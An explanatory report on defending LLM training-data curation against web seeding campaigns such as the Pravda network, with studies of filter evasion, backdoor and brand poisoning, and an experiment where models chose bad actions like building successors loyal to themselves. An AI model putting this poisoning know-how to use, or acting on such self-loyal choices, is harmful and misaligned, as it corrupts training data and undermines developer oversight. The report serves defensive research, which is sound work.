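# Defending training-data curation against coordinated seeding of the web

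## How seeded text reaches a training corpus

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Most of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish, so anyone can try to put text where a future model will learn from it. An organised effort to do this in bulk is a seeding campaign, and whoever runs it is a seeder. The developer's chance to stop such text is in the curation pipeline, the steps that turn crawled web pages into training text.

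### The Pravda network

The running example here is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. It has no connection with the Russian newspapers of the same name. *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide*, an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), traces the network to Yevgeny Shevchenko, who helped create a Crimean news aggregator in 2011 and later founded the IT company TigerWeb. The earliest articles date from March 2014. Sites with "Pravda" in their names appeared from 2022, and in February 2024 the French government's disinformation watchdog, VIGINUM, exposed the operation under the name Portal Kombat. The network still expanded, and by early 2025 it had 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions, some in small languages such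 as Welsh and Basque. The sites publish nothing original, and software appears to do all the copying, translating and posting.

In November 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* (2025) put the network at roughly 90 sites and more than 6 million articles. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), from CheckFirst, a Finnish company that monitors the network continuously, gives 15,046,455 articles on 88 sites in 47 languages as of 28 October 2026. Part of the increase is due to older articles that the company had missed and recovered when it rebuilt its archive. Its yearly figures are a better guide to the network's pace, which has held roughly steady, with 6.8 million articles in 2025 (about 18,600 a day) and 5.2 million in the first ten months of 2026 (about 17,300 a day). The European Union's sanctions on TigerWeb and its founder, imposed in July 2025, have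 made little visible difference.

DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) follows one story through the network. On 3 February 2026, twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels reported, in eleven languages, that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had told the Belgian prime minister by phone that the front was in a catastrophic state and that Ukraine was running out of soldiers. They cited Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab concluded that it probably never happened.

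The American Sunlight Project, a Washington group, examined 108 new domains and subdomains for *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). It found largely identical automated pages and judged that the network "appears to be set up to flood" language models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls that intention almost certain, citing a file on the English-language site that tells crawlers where they may go and a sitemap that lists pages for them to collect. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose public web archive underlies most open training corpora, had stored roughly 40,000 of the site's articles by November 2025.

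The claim that the network targets training data is still an inference. The network is years older than ChatGPT. New domains appeared shortly before the European and Georgian elections of 2024, and one aimed at the United States appeared the day before its presidential election, which suggests an interest in human voters. Reposting also gets sanctioned outlets' content around the blocks on their own sites, and ordinary publishers also use sitemaps to attract search engines. The dispute matters less to a developer than it might seem, because the text enters the archive whatever its publishers intended.

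### Other seeders and their aims

Like Russia, China has a network of this kind. Glassbridge, which Google's threat analysts identified in 2024, is a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute state media under other names. The firms' sites also carry paid press releases. When DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the name of one company advertised this way, the model reliably completed the company's phone number and web address. The advertiser was probably buying ordinary publicity, but a company that seeded text deliberately would also want models to recommend it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, modelled that aim by training small models on text that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault.

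TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes anti-AI activists' goal as feeding future systems bad material until they become less useful. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 25 Reddit communities, found that only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions in the communities devoted to the conflict over AI involved data poisoning. A few developers do most of the poisoning. One runs Poison Fountain, a service that answers crawlers with freshly generated text and code containing deliberate errors, and wrote more than half of the posts in the service's own forum. Other activists run tarpits, endless mazes of generated pages meant to waste a crawler's time, and any tarpit text that ends up in a corpus is mostly a side effect.

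Some people, many of them well-meaning, want to change how future models represent themselves. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, worries that models have learned from thousands of frightening stories about AI. He cites a report by Anthropic that its model Claude, when given an ethical test unlike those in its later training, treated the prompt as the start of a drama and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining to expect of an AI. Publishing hopeful AI stories in bulk for models to learn from would still be a seeding campaign, and someone with worse intentions could publish frightening stories in the same way.

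These aims leave different traces. A state or a seller needs to repeat the same claim, and a developer can search for that repetition. Poison Fountain has no message and serves new text at every request. Hopeful fiction about AI may be well written and contain nothing false, so a search for errors would miss it. Seeders also don't need their own website. Graf and colleagues studied text that outsiders leave in the comment sections of legitimate sites, where it appears beside legitimate writing.

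### One page on its way through

Suppose a developer is building an English corpus and the crawl reaches the English version of the Zelenskyy story. The steps below follow the pipelines behind FineWeb, C4, DCLM and Dolma 3, four public training corpora. The order of the steps varies somewhat between pipelines.

First, a crawler has to fetch the page. Common Crawl's monthly releases each hold about two billion items. Its crawler saves the raw code that a web server sends but does not run scripts, so if a page loads its text by script, the archived copy lacks that text. This has unintentionally kept most of Glassbridge's propaganda out of the archive, but it does not exclude Pravda's articles, whose text loads without scripts.

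An extraction program then reduces the page to its main text and discards menus, boilerplate and advertisements. Programs differ in what they keep. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, FineWeb's extractor removed a long list of links as navigation, while C4's kept it. User comments usually stay in the extracted text, mixed with the article.

Rule-based filters check the form of the remaining text. Dolma 3's rules cover document length, word length, the ratio of symbols to words and repetition, and they include a list of blocked addresses. Layout can strongly affect what passes. When Zhang and colleagues filled pages with meaningless machine-generated text, FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of them. It kept 16.4% after the researchers removed the full stops at the ends of paragraphs. The same team found that most of Poison Fountain's text failed a single rule, which requires most words to contain a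 letter, but that this rule removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. The Zelenskyy item is ordinary prose and should pass unless it is too short.

A language filter keeps pages in the wanted language. Dolma 3's filter requires a small classifier to put the probability of English above 0.65 and the page to contain at least two very common English words. This would remove the story's ten versions in other languages from an English corpus. A developer building a Polish or Greek corpus would keep the version in that language, and would probably have less other text to offset it. Language filters don't check whether text makes sense, and FineWeb's rated one page of tarpit gibberish as English with a confidence of 0.985.

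A quality classifier, which is a small model, then scores each page's likely usefulness for training. Developers usually train it on a stand-in for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value, and a confident expository style can earn a high score whatever the content. The classifier for FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, scored Poison Fountain's text at 1.21 and ordinary FineWeb text at 1.14, although human checkers found at least one defect in 69.6% of the Poison Fountain text they read. A machine-translated news brief might score lower than either, but that would be because of its style, which a better translation would fix.

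Deduplication is the only filtering step that compares pages with one another. It finds near-duplicates, texts that share most of their wording, and keeps one of each set. It works well against simple repetition. One homemade tarpit served a small pool of pages under many addresses, and its 179 stored captures amounted to 55 distinct documents. But a translated or reworded story counts as a new document. Deduplication also destroys the evidence that many sites carried the same story, unless the developer has kept the counts.

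The remaining text goes into the training mix, and the developer decides how often to sample each source. Trusted collections could in principle displace the rest if sampled heavily enough, but they are tiny. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available to Dolma 3, and Wikipedia supplies 0.067%.

The Zelenskyy story could be filtered out at several of these points, but not because it is false or because nineteen sister sites also published it. Graf and colleagues observe that the filters assess each document separately and were not designed to detect hostile insertions. Coordination shows only across pages and sites, so a filter that examines one document at a time cannot detect it. The list of blocked addresses is a partial exception because it can stop a network, but only one that somebody has already identified by other means. Commercial developers also run private filters, which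 may be better than the public ones, but outside researchers have not been able to test them.

### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can repeat a Pravda story either because it trained on the text or because it searched the web when the user asked, which is called retrieval, and summarised a Pravda page from the results. An operator can immediately stop retrieval of Pravda pages by blocking the site, and the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) suggests a regularly updated exclusion list for this purpose.

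Once a model has been trained on a seeded falsehood, blocking the website it came from doesn't remove it. Later training can weaken what was planted, so DFRLab overstates the case when it says the only cure is to retrain the whole model, at great expense. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, instruction tuning, which turns a raw model into an assistant, removed most of the planted brand preference in the larger models. However, those models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and some of the preference usually remained. A developer also has to suspect that a model has learned a particular falsehood before checking whether it is gone.

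Most of the published figures on Pravda and chatbots concern answers that can draw on live search, and they vary widely. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports a test by the ratings company NewsGuard in which leading chatbots accepted the network's false narratives 33.5% of the time. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, but Pravda accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The results differ largely because NewsGuard tested stories that the network was known to push, while the Latvian study looked at election answers in general.

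Neither figure settles what models have absorbed in training, because a citation records what a search returned, and claims learned in pretraining come without citations. Blocking Pravda in an assistant's search results also doesn't remove the copies already in Common Crawl, which the builders of the next corpus will download.

### The defender's task

To catch what the standard filters miss, a developer needs to know about sources as well as documents. Source reputation is a score for how far to trust a host, which is a website identified by its address. The score can draw on links, expert ratings, the site's age or its past content. Provenance is the record of where a text came from, who published it and when. Until someone connects its host to TigerWeb, a developer sees the Zelenskyy page only as a news brief from an unfamiliar site. After that, the developer can remove the page or downweight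 its source, which means sampling the source less often in training. Either choice can produce a false positive, an innocent page or site that the developer treats as part of a campaign. Examples include a fact-check that repeats the story of the phone call to refute it, or a small Basque news site that resembles a Pravda subdomain mainly because it is new and in Basque.

A developer first measures how much seeded text gets through and whether it changes a model, because a campaign that already fails at the crawl needs no further response. The developer then scores sources, since one score covers every page on a host. Scores are of little use for a site that appeared last week, so the developer also looks for networks of sites that seem independent but share an operator. The Pravda sites, for example, shared an advertising code with TigerWeb. If the operators have hidden such links or used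 other people's sites, the developer can still look for the same narrative repeated in different words. Finally, the developer chooses a response to what it finds and uses harmless planted documents to test whether the changed pipeline stops what the old one let through.

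## Measuring how much seeded text gets through, and what it does

A developer deciding whether to act against a seeding campaign needs two estimates. The inclusion probability is the chance that a text placed on the web ends up in the final training corpus. The dose is how much seeded text a model must train on before its answers change. Researchers have published rough figures for both, but rarely for the same campaign, kind of text and model.

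### HalfLife

Graf and colleagues estimate inclusion probability with a procedure they call HalfLife. It divides the route into a corpus into three conditions and multiplies their probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that an outsider can put text on a page. P(captured) is the chance that text on such a page survives crawling and extraction, and P(not filtered) is the chance that the extracted page passes the filters.

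To get numbers for user comments, the team took 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead they replaced the comments in the archived copies with short question-and-answer passages, 37.5 words long on average, and ran the pages through the extractor and filters behind Dolma 3. The extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, the rule-based filters passed 28.8%, the language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Multiplied together, the three filters let through 5.5%. The whole route is then

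0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

A further step that removes duplicate documents changed nothing, presumably because the same comment on two different articles still leaves two different documents.

Most of the losses had little to do with the planted comments' content. Pages with their original comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%, and several rounds of AI-assisted rewording did not significantly improve the planted comments' survival. The filters score a page as a whole, and 40 words barely change the score. Many of the pages the language filter removed must never have been in English, so a comment on an English page is more likely than average to survive.

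The 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, including the 96.6% without a comment section. A comment already on a page when it is crawled has about a 4% chance (0.719 × 0.055) of getting through. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% exceeds Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, but a seeder would reach it only by commenting on every page in the crawl that has a comment section. In a larger count by the same team, only about 23% of pages with comment sections took comments without an account. Moderators and spam filters would also remove many comments that a simulation leaves in place, and the crawler has to visit after the comment appears. Other developers' crawlers and filters will give different numbers. The method is more useful than the particular result, since a developer can rerun it on a private pipeline and see which term a new filter changes. A developer can also use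 the same probability to work out how many attempts a seeder needs for each document that gets in.

HalfLife can also rule out a route, such as buying advertising space on thousands of sites at once, which anyone can do. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no advertisement text in any of them. Nearly 93% were empty placeholders that a browser fills later by running a script. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared inside separate frames that text extraction doesn't reach, and the little text outside the frames did not come from advertisers. P(captured) is therefore effectively zero for advertisements of this kind.

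### Auditing the archive

Someone who owns the websites can post without permission, so P(injectable) is 1, and the amount of seeded text that gets through depends on how many pages the crawler collects and how many of those the filters keep. DFRLab's April 2026 audit measured collection. Common Crawl had 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site itself grew even faster, so the archive has only part of it.

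Even 40,000 pages are at most 0.002% of a single monthly release, but DFRLab expects them to skew future models' answers on Russian foreign policy. Developers have to measure exposure topic by topic, because such skew is possible on a subject for which Pravda supplies most of the text but unlikely on one that thousands of newspapers cover.

DFRLab also looked for traces inside a model by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base the openings of known articles and checking whether it continued with the rest. This works best on a base model, which has not had instruction tuning. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times during 2023. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation,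 Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

The Doppelgänger test is too weak to support DFRLab's reading of the result as a sign that the operation has made little progress with language models. Models recite mainly what they have seen many times, and a model may pick up a claim from pages whose wording it can't reproduce. The RT result has the opposite weakness, because a model that can continue an article from its first sentence may still reject the article's claim when a user asks about it. Pravda itself remains untested, since most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ends in December 2023.

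The Glassbridge sites show why a developer should count text rather than addresses. Their articles load by script, and the archived pages that DFRLab opened were empty. The press releases on the same sites were archived with their text, and the model could recite one almost verbatim, an announcement by the Chinese state channel CGTN of a documentary about the Iraq War. A list of archived addresses would have made the empty pages look as dangerous as the press releases.

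### How much text it takes

The most quoted figure for how many poisoned documents an attack needs is 250, from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (words and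 word fragments).

DFRLab overstates this result when it cites it as evidence that 250 documents can compromise a model's answers. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so adding clean text doesn't teach the model a different response to it. But a claim about Ukraine's president competes with everything else in the corpus about him, and a larger corpus usually contains more about him. Souly and colleagues tested only narrow backdoors, found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them, and did not test whether any would survive training as an assistant.

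Text that carries a backdoor is also easier to destroy than text that makes a plain claim. Some developers use an AI model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to pages with planted text, random characters that can teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%.

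Their brand experiments come closer to measuring belief. For each of three pairs of companies, the team wrote short passages praising one company and made them 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, before and after instruction tuning.

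| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% planted | Before tuning, 0.1% planted | After tuning, 0.001% planted | After tuning, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the corpus, much as with backdoors. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model at 0.1% received about 2.6 million planted tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.01% received about 2.8 million. Their preferences shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points, although the larger model was trained on eleven times as much text overall. This is only a rough check, since larger models may also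 learn more from each passage. The clean models also had almost no preference between the companies, so the planted passages had little to overcome. Web text is much more consistent about whether NATO is fighting in Ukraine than about the merits of Citroën and Renault.

After tuning, the two largest models kept less than 15% of the effect at the highest dose. They kept almost none of it when the planted passages had no question-and-answer labels, the format most like ordinary web text. The team evaluated only 20 statements per pair of companies, so differences of a point or two in the table mean little.

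Real propaganda in a larger model proved more durable. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They looked for long sequences of words shared with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl. More than 3.1 million CulturaX documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other hosts, so a list of state outlets would miss them.

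The team continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, an open model trained on little Chinese, on one of three collections: scripted articles, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web text. They then gave it ordinary English-language training as an assistant. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's politics more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The other two collections moved answers in the same direction, but less. Some of the shift therefore comes from training on any Chinese text, but scripted articles had a larger effect than other state-controlled news, which suggests that the state's wording also contributes. Answers in Japanese and, more weakly, Korean shifted too, because those languages share some written characters with Chinese.

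The 80% figure is the share of comparisons that the retrained model won, so it doesn't measure how much warmer the answers became. The 6,400 articles also came at the end of pretraining, in a language the model barely knew, and the assistant training that might have diluted their effect was in English. Each of these conditions probably reduced the number of articles needed, compared with seeding a corpus for a new model. The conditions are realistic, though, for a developer adapting an existing model to a language with little text.

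Waight and colleagues found a matching pattern in commercial models. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China and judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable to the government in 75.3% of cases. The team thinks this influence has so far been an unintentional by-product of writing for Chinese readers.

### Text about AI itself

The closest evidence on seeding meant to change a model's self-conception comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team removed most discussion of AI, discarding about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes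 choices and behaved badly for one model and well for the other. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. One such choice was whether to build a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing the discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding stories of well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Adding stories of badly behaved AI raised it to 51%.

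Those results are for scenarios that the artificial documents covered. On 1,503 questions they didn't cover, the model trained on the frightening documents chose the bad action 40% of the time, the same as the model trained on ordinary text, while the hopeful documents still lowered the rate to 6%. When the frightening documents had been present throughout pretraining, assistant training reversed their effect, and that model chose the bad action less often than the ordinary one. The hopeful documents kept most of their effect. After assistant training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model.

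This result makes hopeful seeding look far more powerful than hostile seeding, but the experiment used more than five billion tokens of text written to match the test. In a ten-trillion-token corpus, 1% would be a hundred billion tokens. The test consisted of choices between two written options, and the team trained each model only once. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of text would be enough for larger models.

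Timing mattered as much as quantity. About 500 million tokens of the same material, placed only in the last tenth of base-model training or later, had a larger effect on the base models than ten times as many tokens spread over the whole run. Frightening documents placed late could also cause an increase in bad choices that persisted after assistant training. A seeder can't choose when a page appears in training, but developers often save a selected mix for the final stage, and half of the mix that Tice and colleagues used at that stage was long web documents. The probability that seeded text enters that final mix is therefore worth measuring separately.

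### Seeding or missing coverage

Outside a laboratory, nobody knows how much seeded text a model was trained on, and a chatbot may repeat a Pravda story for another reason. The topic may be a data void, meaning that reliable sources have published little or nothing on it, so the chatbot uses whatever its search returns. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that data voids explain most of what NewsGuard and others attributed to grooming, the common name for seeding text so that chatbots will repeat it.

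In April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, repeating each from Britain and Switzerland and collecting 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, mostly to report that the claim was disputed or unverified. Nearly all the citations concerned details that mainstream outlets had not covered, and none appeared in answers to the three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The team also criticises NewsGuard's test, which produced a rate of about a third, for using obscure questions and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

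Grooming could work without producing Pravda citations across all kinds of question, although Alyukov and colleagues reason otherwise. Their chatbots were searching the web, so the citations aren't evidence of what the models had learned in training. Seeded text should also have most influence where nothing competes with it, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes grooming as an attempt to target those gaps. Alyukov and colleagues answer that Pravda doesn't appear to target gaps, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not anyone else has covered the subject. But Pravda posts some 17,000 articles a day, so it will fill many gaps without targeting them.

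GDI's test of October 2026 asked models about voids, using claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore, such as the supposed capture of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim it was asked about in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of another 128. These figures are far higher than the 5% from 2025, in part because GDI asked only about voids and counted a claim as repeated even when the answer attributed it to Russia's defence ministry and added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Mistral was asked about Volnoye eight times, and its answers ranged from a flat confirmation to a statement that there was no evidence.

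GDI also tried excluding a list of 191 sites from Claude's search. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of 34), and the sample was too small to show whether the list helped. The claims may have reached Claude through sites not on the list, or Claude may have gone along with the wording of the question. Training is an unlikely source for the newest claims. The Volnoye report dates from July 2026, probably too late for either model to have learned it in pretraining.

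Turning search off is the simplest way to separate the effects of training from those of retrieval. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports a benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language that tested 60 models this way on 75 questions in three languages. Anthropic's models scored best and Mistral's were in the bottom third, so models differ even without search. But some of the questions were deliberately manipulative, and a poor score may reflect a tendency to agree with the user more than anything in the training data.

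Comparing languages with search off doesn't settle the question either. In September 2026 Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, a series of chatbot audits, found that the Chinese model Qwen3.7 Plus denied in English and Romanian that Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, but answered correctly in Russian.

A better test would use the dates in DFRLab's audit. Common Crawl held almost nothing from the English Pravda site before November 2024 and tens of thousands of pages a year later. A developer with similar models trained before and after that growth could turn search off and ask both about older claims that only Pravda carried. If only the newer model repeats the claims, training is the likely cause. If both do, the answers probably come from guesswork or the wording of the question.

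Even then, the developer would not know whether the claims took hold because Pravda published so much or because nobody else published anything on the subject. To find out, a developer would have to train small models on every combination of large and small amounts of seeded and reliable text about the same subject. Graf, Waight, Tice and their colleagues all varied the text they added, but none varied how much reliable text opposed it. If a modest amount of reliable text cancels the effect, a developer can protect a thinly covered topic by adding good sources, even without finding every seeded page; otherwise, the developer has to find and remove the seeded pages.

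## What search engines learned from fighting web spam

Search engines have faced a similar problem since the 1990s, when people began publishing pages in bulk to push particular sites up the search rankings. The industry calls these pages web spam. Several defences that developers now consider for training data were first used against web spam, and researchers have measured how well some of them work.

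### From keywords to links

Early search engines relied heavily on the words on a page. The page's owner controls those words, so spammers could use keyword stuffing, which means adding unrelated words to draw in more searchers. A pornography site might put thousands of these keywords on its home page, often in hidden text, to attract people searching for something else.

PageRank, which Larry Page, Sergey Brin and two colleagues at Stanford described in 1998, uses evidence that the owner controls less: links from other sites. A site scores highly if high-scoring sites link to it. As a formula,

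r = a·T·r + (1 − a)·u

Here r is the list of all sites' scores. T describes the links: a site that links to three others passes a third of its score to each. The list u gives each of the N sites on the web an equal share, 1/N. The number a, usually 0.85, sets how much of the total score comes through links. For a single site p, the formula becomes

r(p) = a × (sum of r(q)/ω(q) over all sites q that link to p) + (1 − a)/N

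where ω(q) is the number of sites that q links to. A computer starts with rough scores and applies the formula repeatedly until the ranking settles, which takes about 20 rounds.

The last term is the weak point, because every site receives (1 − a)/N merely for existing and can pass most of it on. A spammer can therefore build a link farm, which is a group of worthless sites that all link to one target. A farm of a thousand sites gives the target a thousand small contributions.

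Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, closed this gap by changing one term:

t = a·T·t + (1 − a)·d

The list d, which replaces u, divides the starting score among a small set of seed sites that a person has checked and gives every other site zero. Trust therefore begins at the seeds and flows along links, shrinking by 15% at each step and splitting wherever a site links to several others. New farm sites start with no trust, however many the spammer registers. The method assumes that good sites seldom link to bad ones.

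### A worked example

This example uses a web of six sites. A newspaper links to a university and a local news site, and both link back. An online casino has built a farm of two sites that link to it, and it links back to both. The newspaper is the only seed. The last column shows what happens after the local news site, which still links to the newspaper, sells the casino a link.

| Site | PageRank | Trust | Trust after the sale |
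|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper (seed) | 0.243 | 0.541 | 0.327 |
| University | 0.128 | 0.230 | 0.139 |
| Local news site | 0.128 | 0.230 | 0.139 |
| Casino | 0.243 | 0 | 0.213 |
| Farm site 1 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.091 |
| Farm site 2 | 0.128 | 0 | 0.091 |

Without the farm's links, the casino would have the minimum PageRank, 0.15/6 = 0.025. With them, its PageRank is 0.85 × (0.128 + 0.128) + 0.025 = 0.243, the same as the newspaper's. PageRank can't separate the two because their links form the same pattern. TrustRank separates them completely, since no path leads from the newspaper to the casino.

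One link bought from the local news site undoes this. The site now passes the casino half of its trust, less the 15%, or 0.059. The casino and its farm link only to each other, so the trust circulates among them, and the casino ends up with 0.213, more than the news site has.

A web this small exaggerates the damage. The farm multiplies the trust that enters it by about 3.6 at any scale, but a real news site splits its trust among many outgoing links. If the seller had 100 outgoing links, the casino would end up with about 3% of the seller's trust. That is still more than an honest new site with no incoming links would have, because its trust is zero.

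### The original test

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on everything that AltaVista, then a leading search engine, had indexed by August 2003, which was several billion pages on 31 million sites. To find useful seeds, they ran PageRank with all the links reversed, which favours sites from which a reader can reach many others. Many of the top-ranked sites were spam, because spammers had copied an entire public web directory, including its links. The team took the first 25,000 sites, discarded those that no major directory listed, and inspected 1,250 of the remainder by hand. They kept only 178 as seeds, each controlled by an identifiable body such as a university, government agency or company.

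For the test, the team sorted all the sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 groups with equal total scores. The first group held 86 sites and the last held 5 million. Gyöngyi inspected 50 sites from each group. Of these 1,000 sites, he classified 613 as good and 135 as spam. Most of the other 252 were dead or empty, but he couldn't assess 43 of them, mainly East Asian sites, largely because he had no translation.

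Almost 20% of the classified sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, as were half of those in the ninth and tenth groups. Ranking the sites by trust instead left virtually no spam in the top five groups.

In the same data, trust worked less well as a cut-off. Keeping only the top ten trust groups would have removed 45% of the good sites in the sample, and 14% of the sites kept would have been spam, compared with 18% in the whole sample. TrustRank was good at finding a small number of very safe sites but poor at sorting the rest. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they all scored zero.

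### Going after the link sellers

Once links had value, spammers found ways to get them from good sites. They posted links on unmoderated message boards or published useful material, such as copies of software manuals, to attract links to a site that also promoted their spam. They also bought links.

Anti-TrustRank, a later variant of TrustRank, looks for sites that sell links. It starts from known bad sites and follows links backwards, spreading distrust to the sites that link to them, then to the sites that link to those. This works because link-spam sites tend to link heavily to one another.

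Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions*, applied this approach to news. They started with 3,211 news sites that earlier projects had rated for reliability, and with data on which sites linked to them most. Using a fifth of the unreliable sites as a guide, they identified 250 link schemes, which are sites that exist mainly to sell or supply links in bulk. After deleting those sites' links from the data, they used a statistical model to predict that search traffic would fall by 35% for unreliable news sites and by 11% for reliable ones. When they also gave less weight to links that a site repeats across many pages, the predicted falls were 32% and 5%.

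The effect was much smaller across the whole web. The team repeated the exercise on Common Crawl's public map of links, with 93.9 million domains and 1.6 billion links, and used Anti-TrustRank to lengthen the list of link schemes. This time they could compute PageRank directly. Unreliable news sites lost 10% of their PageRank and reliable ones lost 2%. Some of that gap comes from the method, which identifies link schemes by their links to unreliable sites.

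The team penalised links rather than the sites they pointed to, because an owner can't control who links to a site, but innocent sites still lost PageRank. About 3,200 of the more prominent sites that lost at least half their PageRank had a known category. They included 172 government and legal sites, 89 universities and colleges, and some apparently reliable local news sites, but only 34 sites in alternative health, gambling or sports betting. Link sellers may link to respectable institutions as camouflage. Wikipedia was among the ten sites with the highest distrust scores because it links to so many sites. It normally tags its links so that search engines will ignore them, but Common Crawl's map doesn't record the tag.

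A stricter rule counted a site as a link scheme only if it had high distrust scores for both unreliable news and fraudulent casinos, since a site that promotes both is probably selling links. Of the 70 sites with the highest scores, 65 were link schemes, and 25 of those belonged to one network whose links were for sale on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. The stricter rule affected about a million fewer domains, but it reduced the PageRank of unreliable news sites by only 5%. A developer who uses links to find suspect sources will also have to choose between catching more of them and harming fewer legitimate sites.

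### Content farms, expired domains and AI pages

Spammers also learned to produce what search engines rank highly. Content farms publish many inexpensive articles, each written to match a common search. Other spammers buy the domain of a closed site to take over its reputation. The Hairpin, a well-loved independent site run by women, stopped publishing in 2018, and its domain expired in 2023. Search Engine Journal describes how a Serbian DJ bought the domain, filled it with AI-generated articles and put invented men's names on some of the original ones. He told *Wired* that he had wanted the site's authority. Google had removed the site from its results by March 2024.

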